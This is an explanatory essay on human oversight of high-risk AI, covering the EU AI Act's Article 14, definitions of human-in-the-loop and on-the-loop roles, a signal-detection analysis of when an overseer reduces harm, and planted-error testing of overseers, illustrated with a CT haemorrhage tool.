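# Human oversight of high-risk AI and the role of the expert operator

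## What human oversight means and who the overseer is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Laws and policies call for it especially when AI is high-risk, meaning that its errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include AI used to diagnose patients, sift job applications or identify faces. The practice is older than today's AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from automation researchers who have spent decades studying how people supervise aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. But lawmakers who call for oversight rarely specify what the overseer should achieve, and researchers use the same words for quite different arrangements.

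### Operator and overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, is a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the scan shows a haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the scan with these highlights, makes the diagnosis and decides, under time pressure, what should happen to the patient. Afterwards, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift.

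The radiologist who reads the scan is the operator because she does the task with the AI system. The senior radiologist is the overseer, whose job is to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks. Gaube and colleagues place the two in separate layers. In the task layer, the goal is to find the bleed, and the risks are a missed finding, a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. In the oversight layer, the goal is to reduce those risks. The overseer has her own tools, such as software that records diagnoses for audit or flags likely misdiagnoses. She also has her own constraints, such as how many hours the hospital sets aside for review and whether she has a reliable way to communicate with front-line staff.

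On this account, the organisation has to name the overseer, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a nurse who happens to notice a wrong flag helps the patient but isn't an overseer. In practice, the layers can overlap. Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a specific patient as doing oversight in real time, so one person can hold both roles.

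### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Three phrases describe the human's role in oversight. With a human in the loop, no decision is made without human input. A human on the loop supervises a system that decides by default, and can stop it or change the result. "Human in command" is a looser term. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used it in its 2019 ethics guidelines for the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. In the hospital, that would be the head of radiology, who can decide that the tool should not be used in the emergency department.

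People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" so loosely that the phrases have lost much of their use. "In the loop" can describe an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to replace the loop metaphor with a causal test that asks what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the system produces no output without them. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the system produces the output anyway but they could have changed it.

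Their definitions are stricter than the metaphors. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of that process can produce an output without the person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every run in which nobody outside the process intervenes produces an output, and in some possible run the person prevents, modifies or overrides that output or the process itself.

The radiologist in the CT example is a gate because no diagnosis reaches the ward until she signs it, even if she signs routinely. If the tool also moves high-scoring scans to the top of her reading list without being asked, and she can change the order back, she is a switch for that process. The label therefore depends on the process, as Baum and Laux accept. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate), can only override the choice of route (a switch), and cannot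 intervene when the car brakes in an emergency.

Mixed processes are harder to classify. If a hospital let the tool issue a normal report by itself whenever the score was very low, and sent every other scan to a radiologist, neither definition would fit because only some outputs would need the radiologist. Splitting the process by score and classifying each part separately seems workable, but a buyer then learns little from a vendor's claim to have "a human in the loop" unless the vendor specifies which outputs need a human.

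### The break in the levels of automation

An older way to describe human oversight is by levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the best-known version in 2000, a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without involving the human. They applied it separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The CT tool could therefore rate high for analysis and low for choosing a treatment.

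At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. This is one more step towards machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux point out that it changes the person's role in kind, from permitting an action to stopping one. The difference matters most when the person is busy. At level 5 a distracted radiologist holds up a patient's treatment, which somebody will notice. At level 6 a distracted radiologist lets the machine's decision through, right or wrong, and to an observer this looks the same as if she had checked it and agreed.

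### When the overseer can act

Switches also differ in timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds. Synchronous oversight happens while the system runs, early enough to change the output in question. Asynchronous oversight comes later, through daily logs or weekly audits, so corrections affect only future outputs. In anticipatory oversight, the person decides before the system runs what it may do, and revises those limits based on how it behaves.

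The senior radiologist's audit is asynchronous. If she finds a missed bleed a week later, she can press for a different alarm threshold or have the tool retrained, and the next patients will benefit, but this patient's diagnosis has already taken effect. The head of department would exercise anticipatory oversight by choosing the score at which the tool raises a flag, provided that the choice concerns this hospital's use and can be revised. Baum and Laux class a choice that nobody can revise as system design, not oversight.

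Reports that wait overnight for review before release still fall under synchronous oversight, because elapsed time itself does not determine whether oversight is synchronous. Baum and Laux's own illustration, decisions that go out only after a batch review, is awkwardly close to a mandatory sign-off, which they class as a gate. Their definitions distinguish the two only by whether the reports would go out if the reviewer were absent.

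For a switch to count as an overseer, Baum and Laux also require systematic preparation and a position from which the person can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves every report without judging it (rubber-stamping) is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything, whereas a watchful senior who finds nothing to correct is overseeing, because she would have caught a bad output. Baum and Laux therefore think a well-run switch can protect people better than the mere human presence that many lawyers think Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. They leave open how much reduction counts as "substantial", which is reasonable because nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

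### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides the work between two bodies. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market; in the example, this is the maker of the CT tool. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, and here that is the hospital. In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place, and these must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

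- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
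- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires the system to make these abilities possible, but it does not require the overseer to use them or to catch a set share of errors.

Article 14 also does not separate the overseer from the operator. Its warning about automation bias applies in particular to systems that give recommendations to people who then decide, and those people are operators in the sense used above. Under the article's wording, the hospital could name the reading radiologist, the senior radiologist or both as overseers. Baum and Laux say that they are not interpreting the Act's own terms, and their concepts distinguish the two roles more clearly than the law does.

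Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may take no action on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. By the causal test, each confirmation is a gate, while the rest of the article describes switches. A wide exception lifts the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can do serious damage.

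The hospital's main duty as deployer, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A provider can therefore meet Article 14 with a well-designed override button while the hospital fails Article 26 by giving the button to someone who is afraid to press it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability, Bauer (2026), the head of a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can observe that the deployer named and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence that the person could overturn a wrong output in practice.

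### When the duties start, and for which systems

These duties do not apply yet. The Act has two routes into the high-risk class, each with its own start date. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including biometrics, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product already covered by EU safety law that needs a third-party assessment. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows that an amending regulation of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

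Medical devices fall under the Annex I route, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The maker of a CT tool that needs third-party assessment and the hospital that uses it therefore have until August 2028 to comply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject the argument that software for sifting CVs avoids the high-risk class because a recruiter confirms every rejection. Readers differ on how broadly to read this. According to Arthur Cox, a law firm, human involvement of any kind does not change the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) agrees that adding a person cannot exempt a system, but notes that the type of involvement may help to show that the system meets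 a condition of Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Bauer paraphrases the draft more narrowly, as saying that a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take the system out of the class. That would leave open whether a person who can overturn it does. The lawyers' reading fits better with the rest of the draft, which gives great weight to the provider's intended purpose and treats the provider's whole presentation of the product as evidence of it.

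The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. In September, its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented the text as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

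### Nine things the human might be for

The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Other rules that require a human have different aims or no stated aim. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price collected nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved. They count anyone who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision as "in the loop", so the list covers operators as well as overseers.

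1. Corrective: to fix the system's factual errors, adapt a generally sound result to an unusual case, or counter bias.
2. Resilience: to take over, or shut the system down, when it fails.
3. Justificatory: to give reasons that make the decision legitimate to those it affects.
4. Dignitary: to treat the people affected as persons and not as data.
5. Accountability: to carry the legal or moral responsibility, whether fairly or as a scapegoat.
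6. Stand-in: to serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
7. Friction: to slow down a process that would otherwise run too fast.
8. "Warm body": to keep a human in a job.
9. Interface: to help people use the system, by entering their information or explaining its results.

One person often fills several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. A hospital that kept a radiologist in the loop only to protect her job might harm patients if she changed more of the system's right answers than its wrong ones. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals with a stake in keeping their jobs tend to present job protection as error correction, which hides the alternative of demanding a more accurate system.

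Error correction is the most familiar reason for human oversight, but having a human involved is little guarantee that errors will be caught. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program, MIDAS, that accused people of benefit fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. The two rates are only roughly comparable, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the others.

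The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies the decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who absorbs the blame need only be present. Crootof and colleagues read the 2021 draft of the AI Act as mixing corrective and dignitary aims, and they found it odd that a law based on product safety should also be used to protect dignity. The final Article 14 keeps the draft's aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

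In the CT example, the weekly audit lets the senior radiologist improve the tool and answer for how the department uses it. But if the hospital has told patients that she will catch the tool's mistakes in their own scans, the audit is not enough, and she needs to see the reports before they go out.

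## The view that the overseer is a safeguard against harm

On one view, the overseer is there to reduce harm. AI systems make mistakes that hurt people, and her job is to make those mistakes rarer or less serious. In its strict form, the view is that there is no other reason to have her. If a hospital found that its patients came to just as much harm with the senior radiologist's checks as without them, it would have no reason to keep the checks, however reassuring people found them.

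There are good reasons to hold this view. Oversight takes experts away from other work and slows decisions. While a senior radiologist re-reads old scans, she isn't reading new ones, and a report that waits for her signature delays a patient's treatment. Preventing harm is a reason for accepting this that patients themselves could share. It is also the reason given in the AI Act, and Article 14(2) stresses the risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. It is also possible to check whether a given overseer prevents harm. The human review at Michigan's benefits agency would have satisfied a rule that required only a person in the process, yet it let through many false accusations of fraud.

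Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most developed version of the account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the claim that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to do that. Their view is less strict than the one in the hospital example above. They accept that oversight can have other aims, such as accountability, but set those aside.

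### The four conditions

On this view, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions reflect what anyone needs in order to avert a risk. There must be an action that would avert it, and the person must be able to carry it out, know that the risk exists and which action would help, and want to help.

*Causal power* means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power she needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the maker. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give her influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores her input by default. In the CT example, the senior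 radiologist would have a pseudo-option if she typed her corrections into the audit software and the emergency department never opened it, because even spotting every missed bleed would not help any patient.

*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about her situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. But suppose the developers trained the CT tool only on adults, nobody told her, and the next scan is of a child. She should distrust a low haemorrhage score, but she doesn't know that. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input, which may matter just as much.

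*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Drugs, a seizure or lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a badly designed job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a task so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Similarly, a radiologist at the end of a night shift, after hundreds of normal scans, may click through to the next patient even though a bleed is visible on the screen and she has the power to act on it.

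*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to mitigate the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of the system's users and others. The obvious failure is ill will, as when a racist who oversees an admissions tool overrides its high rankings of people of colour. Less dramatic failures are probably more common. If the senior radiologist persuaded the hospital board to buy the CT tool, she may be reluctant to document its misses. If she has to file a report when she overrides an output but not when she approves one, she may approve doubtful outputs. Sterz and colleagues also describe a conflict of roles in hiring, where the person who must correct unfair rankings is also the manager who must invite only the strongest candidates.

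Strength in one condition can't make up for the lack of another. Distinguishing the conditions helps anyone designing the job, because different problems need different remedies. Better explanations of the tool's output can improve epistemic access but won't help an exhausted radiologist, and more sleep won't help one whose corrections have no effect. Some problems damage several conditions. Time pressure can deprive a radiologist of knowledge and, if she has only a moment to override the tool, of causal power.

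Sterz and colleagues treat professional competence as a means rather than including it on the list, because a competent overseer is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis and use her powers well. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, but the harm account doesn't depend on that claim.

The AI Act covers the four conditions unevenly. The powers to override and stop the system in Article 14(4) correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding the system correspond to epistemic access. Almost nothing in the text corresponds to fitting intentions, although Sterz and colleagues think the Act's penalties encourage compliance. They also find it odd that the Act singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and many other biases can do similar damage.

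A hospital can't use the four conditions to determine in advance whether its overseer is good enough. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer has enough epistemic access if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. If she turns out to do more harm than good, then by definition her knowledge was insufficient, so no outcome could count against the definition. They defend this vagueness by pointing out, correctly, that different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power. But it makes the conditions more useful for explaining why an overseer failed than for showing that she succeeds, which requires counting errors.

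### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues use a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. They define the effectiveness of oversight as the reduction in the frequency and severity of harms. By this definition, an overseer who follows every procedure but does not reduce harm to patients is ineffective.

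They describe three ways to achieve that reduction, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** The human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If the CT tool crashes, a radiologist reads the scans unaided. She needs to know the state of the queue and which patients are urgent, or the transfer itself becomes dangerous.
- **Error detection.** The system is running normally but produces a bad output, and the overseer notices and decides whether to override it. Here the tool scores a real bleed as normal and gives no sign that anything is wrong.
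- **Synergy.** The overseer intervenes on the bad outputs and relies on the good ones, up to the point where the human and the system together do better than either would alone.

The middle grade that Gaube and colleagues propose doesn't quite meet their own definition. An overseer can be excellent at detecting errors and still increase total harm if she also changes many correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues consider the risks that humans introduce only at the level of synergy. On a strict harm account, those risks belong at every level, because a patient who has surgery for a bleed that isn't there suffers the same harm whether the tool or the person checking it made the mistake.

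### Oversight as signal detection

Researchers count both kinds of mistake using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers, treating errors in the system's outputs as the signal. They separate two factors that determine an overseer's performance. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and *response bias* is how readily she reports an error given a certain amount of evidence.

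In the CT example, every output gives the radiologist some evidence that the tool has made a mistake. Wrong outputs usually give more evidence than right ones, but the two overlap, since a subtle bleed can look like normal tissue and a harmless calcium deposit can look like blood. She overrides the tool when the evidence passes her threshold. Her hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and her false-override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs she changes.

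Both rates rise when she lowers her threshold and fall when she raises it. A hospital that tells her to "be more critical" will therefore get more needless changes along with more corrected errors, unless it also improves her sensitivity, for instance with better images, better training or more time per scan.

Langer and colleagues use "error" to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to treat as an error because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, and people disagree about which one is right. It can also be harder to detect. If the CT tool misses more bleeds in women than in men, an overseer who looks at one output at a time has almost no sensitivity to this kind of error, however skilled she is, because it shows only when someone compares results across many patients.

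### When an overseer reduces harm

With these two rates, it is possible to work out when an overseer does more good than harm. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *M* the cost of a missed error and *W* the cost of a wrong override. For each output, the overseer prevents an expected cost of e·h·M, because a share *e* of the outputs are wrong and she corrects a share *h* of those. She adds an expected cost of (1−e)·f·W, because the remaining outputs are right and she spoils a share *f* of them. She reduces harm only if

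e·h·M > (1−e)·f·W

An overseer whose accuracy sounds respectable can still increase the number of errors. If 2% of a hospital's 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, an overseer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-override rate of 3% corrects 14 of the 20 errors. But she also changes 3% of the 980 right outputs, which adds about 29 new errors and brings the total to about 35.

The right outputs outnumber the wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false-override rate, *f*, leads the overseer to override many correct outputs. If a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, *f* has to stay below about 1.4% for her to be of any use. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, *f* can be as high as about 14%, and the overseer in the example is well worth having.

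Fixing the bad result may not require replacing her with someone sharper. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the evidence from right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their peaks. A hit rate of 70% with a false-override rate of 3% puts the peaks about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Even if that distance stays fixed, so that she is no better at reading scans, she can do better by waiting for stronger evidence before she overrides. If missed errors and false overrides are equally bad, she does best when she overrides only on evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Her hit rate then falls to about 34% and her false-override rate to about 0.24%, and the number of errors drops from 20 to about 16.

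| Per 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong | Hit rate | False-override rate | Errors after review | Cost at equal weights | Cost if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | – | – | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Quick to override | 70% | 3% | 35 | 35 | 89 |
| Slow to override | 34% | 0.24% | 16 | 16 | 135 |

The same radiologist is harmful, mildly useful or very useful depending on where she sets her threshold and how bad a missed error is. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, being quick to override the tool is very close to the best she can do. Hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of an overseer. A hospital that rewarded its staff for catching more of the tool's errors could easily increase the total harm.

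The formula also doesn't determine how heavily to weigh one kind of error against the other. How many needless transfers to a neurosurgical ward are as bad as one missed haemorrhage is a value judgement, and people will differ on it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of the seminar behind the Gaube framework, similarly says of the law that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement and that legal criteria alone won't settle it.

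In practice, the sum is messier in a few ways:

- Wrong overrides don't all cost the same. If the radiologist dismisses a flag that was correct, she causes a missed bleed herself, and that costs as much as one the tool missed. The ten-to-one ratio holds only if her wrong overrides are mostly false alarms, so the hospital should really do the sum separately for scans with and without a bleed.
- Noticing that an output is wrong is not always enough to put it right. With two possible answers, rejecting one gives you the other. With a drug dose, the overseer can correctly reject the system's figure and replace it with another wrong one. The hit rate should count only outputs that she actually corrects.
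- Her time costs something too, which raises the bar a little further.
- *h* and *f* aren't fixed properties of a person. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it then becomes rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If a better system also makes its overseer less watchful, *e* and *h* fall together and the benefit shrinks faster than the formula with a constant *h* would suggest.

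We can tell from this what to measure, but not what the rates are in real hospitals or offices. A separate section covers that empirical question.

### Testing with planted errors

One way to measure an overseer's hit rate, the share of the system's errors they correct, is to plant errors. The hospital could take 30 old scans with confirmed bleeds, set the tool's output to "normal", mix them in with ordinary scans and count how many the radiologist corrects. Waiting for the system to make 30 errors on its own would be slower, because at an error rate of 2% it would take about 1,500 outputs, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for all of them.

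If she catches all 30 planted errors, her true hit rate could still be below 100%. Someone with a true hit rate of *h* catches all of *n* planted errors with probability hⁿ, if the errors are independent. Setting this probability to 5% gives the lowest hit rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, which is 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is about 90% for 30 out of 30 and 74% for 10 out of 10. One miss in 30 lowers it to about 85%. To show a hit rate of at least 95%, she would need a perfect score on 59 errors.

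The false-override rate needs a separate, larger test. To show with the same confidence that *f* is below the 1.4% from the example, she would have to review about 210 correct outputs without wrongly changing any. A test made up mostly of planted errors provides very little evidence about this rate, even though false overrides do the damage in the example.

Even a large enough test can mislead, and most of the reasons suggest that it will overstate the overseer's performance. The biggest reason is probably the share of errors in the test. Suppose that half of the test outputs are wrong, and the overseer works this out and adjusts her threshold for flagging them. With the same sensitivity as before, and with misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, her best threshold now gives a hit rate of about 89%. On the ward, where 2% of outputs are wrong, her best threshold gives 34%. The hospital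 would be wrong to expect 89% in use, even though she would be right to behave so differently in the two settings. Planting errors at about the natural rate avoids this problem, but then the test takes almost as long as waiting for real errors.

Planted errors may also differ from the errors the tool makes. The test designer can plant only mistakes that somebody has already thought of and knows the answer to. The tool's own mistakes will tend to cluster on difficult scans, which may well be difficult for radiologists too. If the test uses clear bleeds falsely labelled "normal", it measures whether the radiologist looks at the scan at all. This is worth knowing, but it is much easier than catching a mistake on a difficult scan. Thirty variations on one mistake are also closer to one observation than to thirty, so the bound above would be far too optimistic.

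The test setting is also a problem, because an overseer who knows she is being tested will be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. Planting errors in live work would solve this, but a planted error that she misses could reach a patient, which is a worse problem.

A more direct approach is to compare results with and without the overseer. The evaluation group at the seminar listed this comparison as a metric, alongside the overseer's knowledge, motivation and mental workload, and the time taken to resolve a problem. The comparison picks up both kinds of mistake, but it requires cases where someone can later establish the truth. A hospital can get these for head CT scans more easily than an employer can for rejected job applicants.

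### What regulators ask for so far

No regulator yet requires any of these numbers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect future compliance testing to fall between two extremes. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, has received adequate training and has a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when needed and override accurately.

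Checklists take little effort, and Langer and colleagues worry that they allow an organisation to assume its oversight works without checking. The overseer in the worked example above, who turns 20 errors into 35 by pressing her button too often, could still meet every requirement on a checklist, because she knows about automation bias, has been trained and has a button that works. It is also unclear how much a checklist should cover. It could include particular skills, a maximum shift length, or any number of other requirements at any level of detail.

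Empirical tests also have problems. They need people who know how to run user studies, and small companies rarely have any. Results from one setting may not apply to another, since watching an autonomous vehicle requires sustained attention, while checking credit decisions may require training in ethical reasoning. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for example after each system update or staff change. Some risks also have no ground truth to test against. Definitions of fairness, for example, conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them at once, and an overseer who does well by one may do badly by another.

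Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, which would be used where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This seems to be the wrong basis for requiring a test, because even a clear checklist result contains no information about hit rates or false overrides. It would make more sense to base the requirement on the severity of the possible harm. They are surely right, though, that having no standard at all is a problem. Without one, providers can't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement can pass as compliant, because a provider can always argue afterwards that the chosen design was the best available.

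The standard that should fill this gap is the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider who follows the final version will be able to presume that its system complies with the corresponding articles of the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the standard was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Among the main standards for high-risk systems, only the one on quality management had passed that stage. The European standards bodies had introduced a faster procedure for the most delayed drafts and were aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

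The draft is confidential, so outsiders know more about its topics than its content. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German technical association VDE, the standard will give guidance on how oversight fits into risk management, how to build it into the system, what the deployer should do, and what the instructions for use should say about the overseer's competence. It will also cover remote biometric identification. This list doesn't include a measured level of performance. Even if the final text contains one, the presumption won't bind a court. Sterz and colleagues point out that in a dispute judges would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective in that case, and the Act doesn't define "effective".

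Spain has gone furthest towards testing the overseer. AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisor for AI, publishes a guide to Article 14 that recommends a "forced error" mode, which is in effect a planted-error test. The provider builds in this mode, which deliberately makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before the system goes live, and later as training, to see how its staff respond. In one example, an AI system for insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a system for public aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. AESIA allows the mode only in test environments, because it could cause a real error in live use, but it wants the data and cases to match those the system will meet in practice.

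This is a sensible idea and a clear advance on the checklist. The doctor in the example must also supply the right dose, so the test measures whether she can correct errors, not just suspect them. But the guide doesn't specify how many errors to plant or what share the doctor must catch, and neither example checks how often she changes a correct dose. The guide also isn't binding. AESIA wrote it as interim help until the European standards arrive, and in the version of 10 December 2025 it promised an update once the EU had approved the Digital Omnibus.

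### If the machine does better alone

A familiar objection to the harm account is that if preventing harm is the only reason to have an overseer, a good enough machine removes that reason. As AI systems improve, the overseer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake. For the overseer in the example, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-override rate of 3%, the break-even point is an error rate of about 4.1% if a missed error and a false override do equal harm. Once the tool's error rate is lower than that, its patients are safer if she leaves it alone. Sterz and colleagues describe the irony behind this, which critics of oversight had already noticed, that developers often build an AI system to outdo human experts and then the same experts have to oversee it.

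Someone who holds this view strictly should accept most of the objection. If a person's interventions hurt more patients than they help, it is hard to justify her continuing to the additional patients who are harmed. In that case she shouldn't check every output, but there are several reasons why it doesn't follow that nobody should oversee the system.

The error rate is an average, and errors aren't spread evenly. Suppose the CT tool marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. If the same overseer reviews only those 100, she corrects about 10 errors and adds between 2 and 3, which leaves about 12 in total, compared with 35 when she reviews everything. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set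 has one member, the decision goes ahead automatically, and otherwise a human chooses from the set. On some tasks, people who chose from such a set made more accurate decisions. The approach depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, and it misses errors the system makes with high confidence. The uncertain cases may also be harder for the overseer, so her hit rate on them could be below 70%.

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the break-even error rate for the same overseer drops from 4.1% to about 0.4%. Where a missed error can kill someone, a system has to be extremely accurate before a careful human check does more harm than good.

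The third reason, and I think the objection's main weakness, is that nobody knows the current error rate for certain. A hospital knows how the tool performed in past tests, but new scanners, different patients or a software update can change its performance without any visible failure. Gaube and colleagues give this kind of drift as a main reason for oversight that looks at results across many cases. If radiologists no longer check individual outputs, it becomes more important that somebody monitors the overall results and can suspend the tool. However accurate the tool is, someone also has to take over reading the scans when it isn't running.

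Someone who holds this account could also say that the overseer serves other aims, such as accountability or human autonomy. Sterz and colleagues see no inherent conflict between those aims and their own proposal. But the aims can conflict in the case the objection describes, where the overseer makes outcomes worse and somebody wants to keep her anyway. That person then has to say how much additional harm the other aim is worth. The question may have a good answer, but not one that follows from the strict harm account.

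So under this account, people would more often move from routine checks of every output to uncertain cases, audits and emergencies than be removed entirely. The AI Act leaves some room for this because it ties the oversight measures to the system's risks. However, it has no exemption for a high-risk system that outperforms its overseer, so a hospital couldn't drop human oversight altogether. By contrast, AESIA's guide generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when the volume is high, on the grounds that the effects of a wrong decision on someone's rights may be hard to reverse. That concern applies equally to the system's errors and the validator's, but the guide includes no recommendation to count the validator's errors.

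## The view that the overseer should be an expert in control

On the harm account, anyone who lowers the total harm can be the overseer. A second view starts from competence and holds that the person in control of a high-risk system should be a professional who could do the task without it and who uses it as an assistant.

The main argument for this view is that the most dangerous errors look plausible. Suppose the CT tool marks a bright spot beside the skull as a haemorrhage, with a probability of 85%. Anyone can see the spot, but it takes someone who has read many scans to tell whether it is fresh blood or a harmless calcium deposit. In signal detection terms, expertise raises sensitivity, so an expert can correct more wrong outputs without wrongly changing more correct ones.

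An expert may also know things that nobody told the system. The ward may have phoned the radiologist to say that the patient had brain surgery yesterday, so some blood is normal. Some of her knowledge is tacit, meaning she can use it but can't fully put it into words. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) argues that experts' judgement can contain implicit constraints, which somebody has to spell out before an AI system can use them. However, a hospital could give the tool its surgical records, and each such addition leaves less that only the radiologist knows. Someone still has to notice that a fact matters before adding it.

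Finally, an expert can take over. If the tool crashes at night, the patient needs someone who can read the scan.

But people can sometimes check a task they couldn't do themselves, because checking can be much easier than doing. A clerk who can't prescribe can still confirm that a dose is below the printed maximum or that a cited guideline exists, but can't tell whether the guideline suits this patient. The case for an expert is strong for a head CT, where checking the answer means reading the scan. It is weaker for systems whose outputs people can test against a rule or a record.

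### What "expert-in-the-loop" means

People sometimes call this arrangement "expert-in-the-loop", but the phrase has no settled definition. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the word "expert", notes that an earlier survey of human-in-the-loop methods described what experts do without examining what made them experts. Another survey discussed experts only in the analysis of medical images, where they label the data.

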